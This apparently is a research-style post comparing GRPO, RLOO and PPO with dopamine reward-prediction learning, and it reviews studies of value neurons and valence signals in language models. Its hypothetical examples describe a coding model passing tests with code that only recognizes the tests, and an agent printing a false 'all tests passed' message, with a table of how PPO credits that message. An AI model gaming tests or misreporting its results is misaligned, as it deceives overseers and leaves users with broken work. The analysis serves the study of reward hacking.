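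We can see this in a policy with one weight, the log-odds of a correct answer, and the exact success rate $p$ as its baseline. The average update splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{p\,(1-p)^2}_{\text{from correct answers}} + \underbrace{(1-p)\,p^2}_{\text{from wrong answers}} = p(1-p)$$

Correct answers therefore contribute a share $1-p$ of what the policy learns.

| Success rate | Advantage of a correct answer | Average update | Share from correct answers |
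|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.9 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.99 | +0.01 | 0.0099 | 1% |

Early in training the policy learns mostly from rare successes, and later mostly from rare failures. With raw 0/1 rewards, the average update would be the same in every row, but all of it would come from correct answers. So the same reward of 1 has a different effect on the policy as the model improves, as it would on an animal that has come to expect a juice reward.

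The difference between group-relative advantages and raw rewards could affect a model's values once it always succeeds. Suppose a coding model passes every test on a prompt, half the time by solving the problem and half the time by writing code that only recognizes the tests. Every group-relative advantage is then zero, so this prompt no longer changes how often the model uses each method. With raw rewards, the proportions would drift at random, much as in Williams's two-action example, and the model could end up using one method almost exclusively.

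Expected success really does stop teaching in GRPO and RLOO, then, and it does so for bad habits as well as good ones. More training on this prompt won't remove the shortcut unless the grader starts to penalize it. (Updates from other prompts could still shift the mixture, since they change the same weights.)

### Value that passes to cues

In the monkey recordings, the dopamine response moves from the juice to the light that predicts it. Byrnes's account similarly requires ideas that predict good things to acquire value of their own. The comparison with GRPO and RLOO fails here because neither method has an equivalent transfer of value.

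Suppose an AI agent repairs software, and when a repair works, the message "all tests passed" usually appears about 100 tokens before the end. A critic has learned this, so its prediction of the grade rises from 0.3 to 0.9 when the message appears. One day the agent prints the message without fixing anything, and the grader gives it zero. For simplicity, we treat the message as one step and assume that the critic's prediction stays at 0.9 until the grade arrives. How much credit does the agent get for printing the message?

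| Training method | Credit for the false message |
|---|---|
| PPO, $\lambda = 0$ (full bootstrapping) | +0.6 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 0.95$ | +0.59 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 0.999888$ | −0.29 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ (no bootstrapping) | −0.3 |
| GRPO or RLOO, expected reward of 0.3 | −0.3 |

With heavy bootstrapping, PPO reinforces the false message because the message has predicted reward in the past. The message itself acts as a reward until the critic corrects its estimate. GRPO and RLOO make the false message less likely straight away because they don't learn to predict what usually follows it.

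A cue can become reinforcing in this way only with bootstrapping, which a reward prediction error doesn't require. Some developers have gone back to using critics for long tasks, which could bring a little of this effect into language-model training. The amount depends heavily on $\lambda$.

Even PPO doesn't match what Byrnes describes, where a person's critic keeps evaluating new plans. PPO's critic affects the weights during training, but it doesn't normally help the model choose its words, and developers don't need it after training. PPO therefore uses a critic to help shape the finished model's habits without giving it a critic.

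### How much of a language model comes from reward?

Byrnes has another reason for not treating current language models as human-like reward learners. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that these models get far more of their abilities from imitating text than from reinforcement learning. An *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes what reinforcement learning adds as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their results.

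Byrnes illustrates the point with a made-up task in which imitation raises the chance of success from almost nothing to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. The first step takes 322 bits of selection (each bit doubles the chance), and the second takes only about 10. Byrnes also estimates that if reinforcement learning used half of all training compute, it might still supply only 0.01% of the information.

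The low figure makes sense for 0/1 rewards, because each reward carries at most one bit, however long the completion, and less as the result becomes more predictable. At a success rate of 0.9, a reward carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 0.99 it carries 0.08.

But the amount of information doesn't reliably indicate its effect on values. One reader objected that a model's goals could take very little information to specify yet matter more than a vast number of facts about the world. Byrnes largely agreed, and added that imitation shapes goals too. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it can use tools, the same prediction can become an action.

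Byrnes expects imitation to give a model roughly human behavior, including human faults, and reinforcement learning to push it towards getting a high score by any means available. Byrnes therefore expects more reinforcement learning to dilute whatever niceness the model picked up from people. If a small amount of reinforcement learning already causes visible problems, that is a bad sign for models that get much more of it.

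Turner's argument doesn't support a forecast this strong, since Turner thinks the habits that earn a reward can differ from a desire for the reward. Neither position depends on whether the advantage is a prediction error. Byrnes is concerned with what the score favors, and subtracting an expected score doesn't change which completions score higher.

### An expectation that the training rule never used

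A model trained without a critic could still contain an expectation of reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for one in the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They call each position in that list a neuron.

Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that reads one layer's hidden state and predicts the final 0/1 reward. The probe learned by reducing its TD errors from one token to the next, while the language model stayed fixed. They then ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them, removed the lowest-ranked ones, and checked how well the rest predicted success from the prompt alone.

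The predictions barely got worse as Xu and colleagues removed neurons. They conclude that less than 1% of the neurons are enough, though the smallest share they list keeping is 1%. They call the remaining neurons value neurons, and found such neurons in several model families and on tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following.

The expectation is rough. Xu and colleagues measured how often the probe scores a problem the model goes on to solve above one it goes on to fail, where guessing would give 0.5. Before the model started writing, value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone averaged 0.62 and did better than the neurons on the smallest model. The 0.67 may also be slightly too high, because it uses the best number of neurons for each comparison. By the end of a response, the figure was mostly above 0.8. Part of the initial "expectation"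 may therefore reflect little more than how hard the question looks.

#### Switching the neurons off

Xu and colleagues next set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with reinforcement learning. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Wanda, in the last column, is an existing method for finding important neurons.

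| Layer | Value neurons off | Random neurons off | Neurons chosen by Wanda off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

They also trained a probe to predict the next token instead of the reward. Switching off the neurons it relied on had no harmful effect, and average accuracy was 76.4%.

The value neurons clearly matter for solving these problems, but it is much less clear that they matter because they represent value. A model may need them for some other part of its reasoning, and removing them would then cause the same collapse in performance.

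Xu and colleagues report that switching off the value neurons in layer 2 hurt reasoning far more than factual recall, which they take as evidence that these neurons are specifically linked to reward. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one set of factual questions and fell by 3.0 on another. But the difference may be partly due to answer length, because a factual answer is usually only a few words long, while a mathematics solution has many more steps where damage could cause a mistake.

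Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They say that a probe trained on different responses might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large values. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but don't report its results.

#### Present before reinforcement learning

The most useful result for this comparison is Xu and colleagues' test of where the value neurons come from. They trained probes on a Qwen2.5 base model, before any reinforcement learning, and on two models other developers had made from it, then measured how far the top 1% of neurons overlapped. The table converts their measure into the approximate share of each set that also appears in the other.

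| Models compared | Shared value neurons |
|---|---|
| Base model and SimpleRL-Zoo | 44% |
| Base model and PPO-Zero | 45% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | 38% |
| Two random sets | 1% |

The third row compares two models that Xu and colleagues say only came from different training pipelines. PPO-Zero's name suggests it was trained with PPO, which normally has a critic, but that isn't enough to treat the row as a comparison between training with and without one. The first two rows are better evidence. If many of the same neurons predict success before any reinforcement learning, neither a critic nor a group mean can have created them. But the overlap is less than half, and neurons with large values could account for some of it, because all three models share the same origin.

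#### "Dopamine neurons"

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons whose activity tracks TD errors. They split each response into paragraphs and estimated the value at each break by sampling several new endings from that point, as in VinePPO. They then trained a second probe to predict the change in estimated value from one paragraph to the next. The activity of one neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

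Across all layers of one model, the average correlation between the probe's predictions and the estimated changes was only 0.28, even though the test kept only changes larger than 0.3. The probe's input was also rescaled by the average activity over the whole response, including parts the model hadn't yet written, so the model couldn't compute that signal as it went along. Still, using the probe's scores to pick the best of four candidates at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, against 67.3% for the best alternative.

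None of this makes the training rule more like dopamine. Xu and colleagues trained the probes, but did not test whether a model compares its own expectation with the reward it gets or whether such a comparison changes its weights. RLOO doesn't use that comparison. If a probe reads an expectation of 0.8 on a prompt that the model solves 30% of the time, a correct completion still gets an advantage of 0.7 on average, rather than the 0.2 that the probe's reading would give. Xu and colleagues say that their terms describe similar computational roles "without establishing a biological correspondence".

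In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B reinforcement-learning problems in its prompt and found evidence of temporal difference learning in its internal activity. A model's weights don't change when it adapts to examples in its prompt, so the finding is about how a trained model can solve a task. It leaves open how training shaped what the model pursues.

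### A general sense of good and bad

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a signal that looks more like Byrnes's valence. They trained several language models to move through mazes made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty and a third neither. They then compared the models' internal activity on moves that led to each emoji.

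The activity patterns for reward and punishment were almost exact opposites. Adding the punishment pattern to a model's activity during unrelated tasks made it describe itself more negatively, refuse more, express more doubt and repeatedly abandon lines of reasoning. Adding the reward pattern had the opposite effects. Both patterns worked even in models that had never been given a maze, so reinforcement learning seems to have built on a contrast between good and bad that was already there. Andy Han's summary, *How's it going*, adds that the contrast tracks whether a model's answers are right, even among answers given with similar confidence. Han and colleagues do not claim that the models experience anything.

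Most of these effects remained when supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples, replaced reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward or baseline, so a behavior can become linked to this contrast without a reward prediction error.

Han also discussed with readers whether the models came to value the rewarded emoji itself. Han had expected them to and had written some questions to test this, but the answers were unclear. Han guesses that the models don't "like" the emoji outside the maze, though nobody has tested this rigorously.
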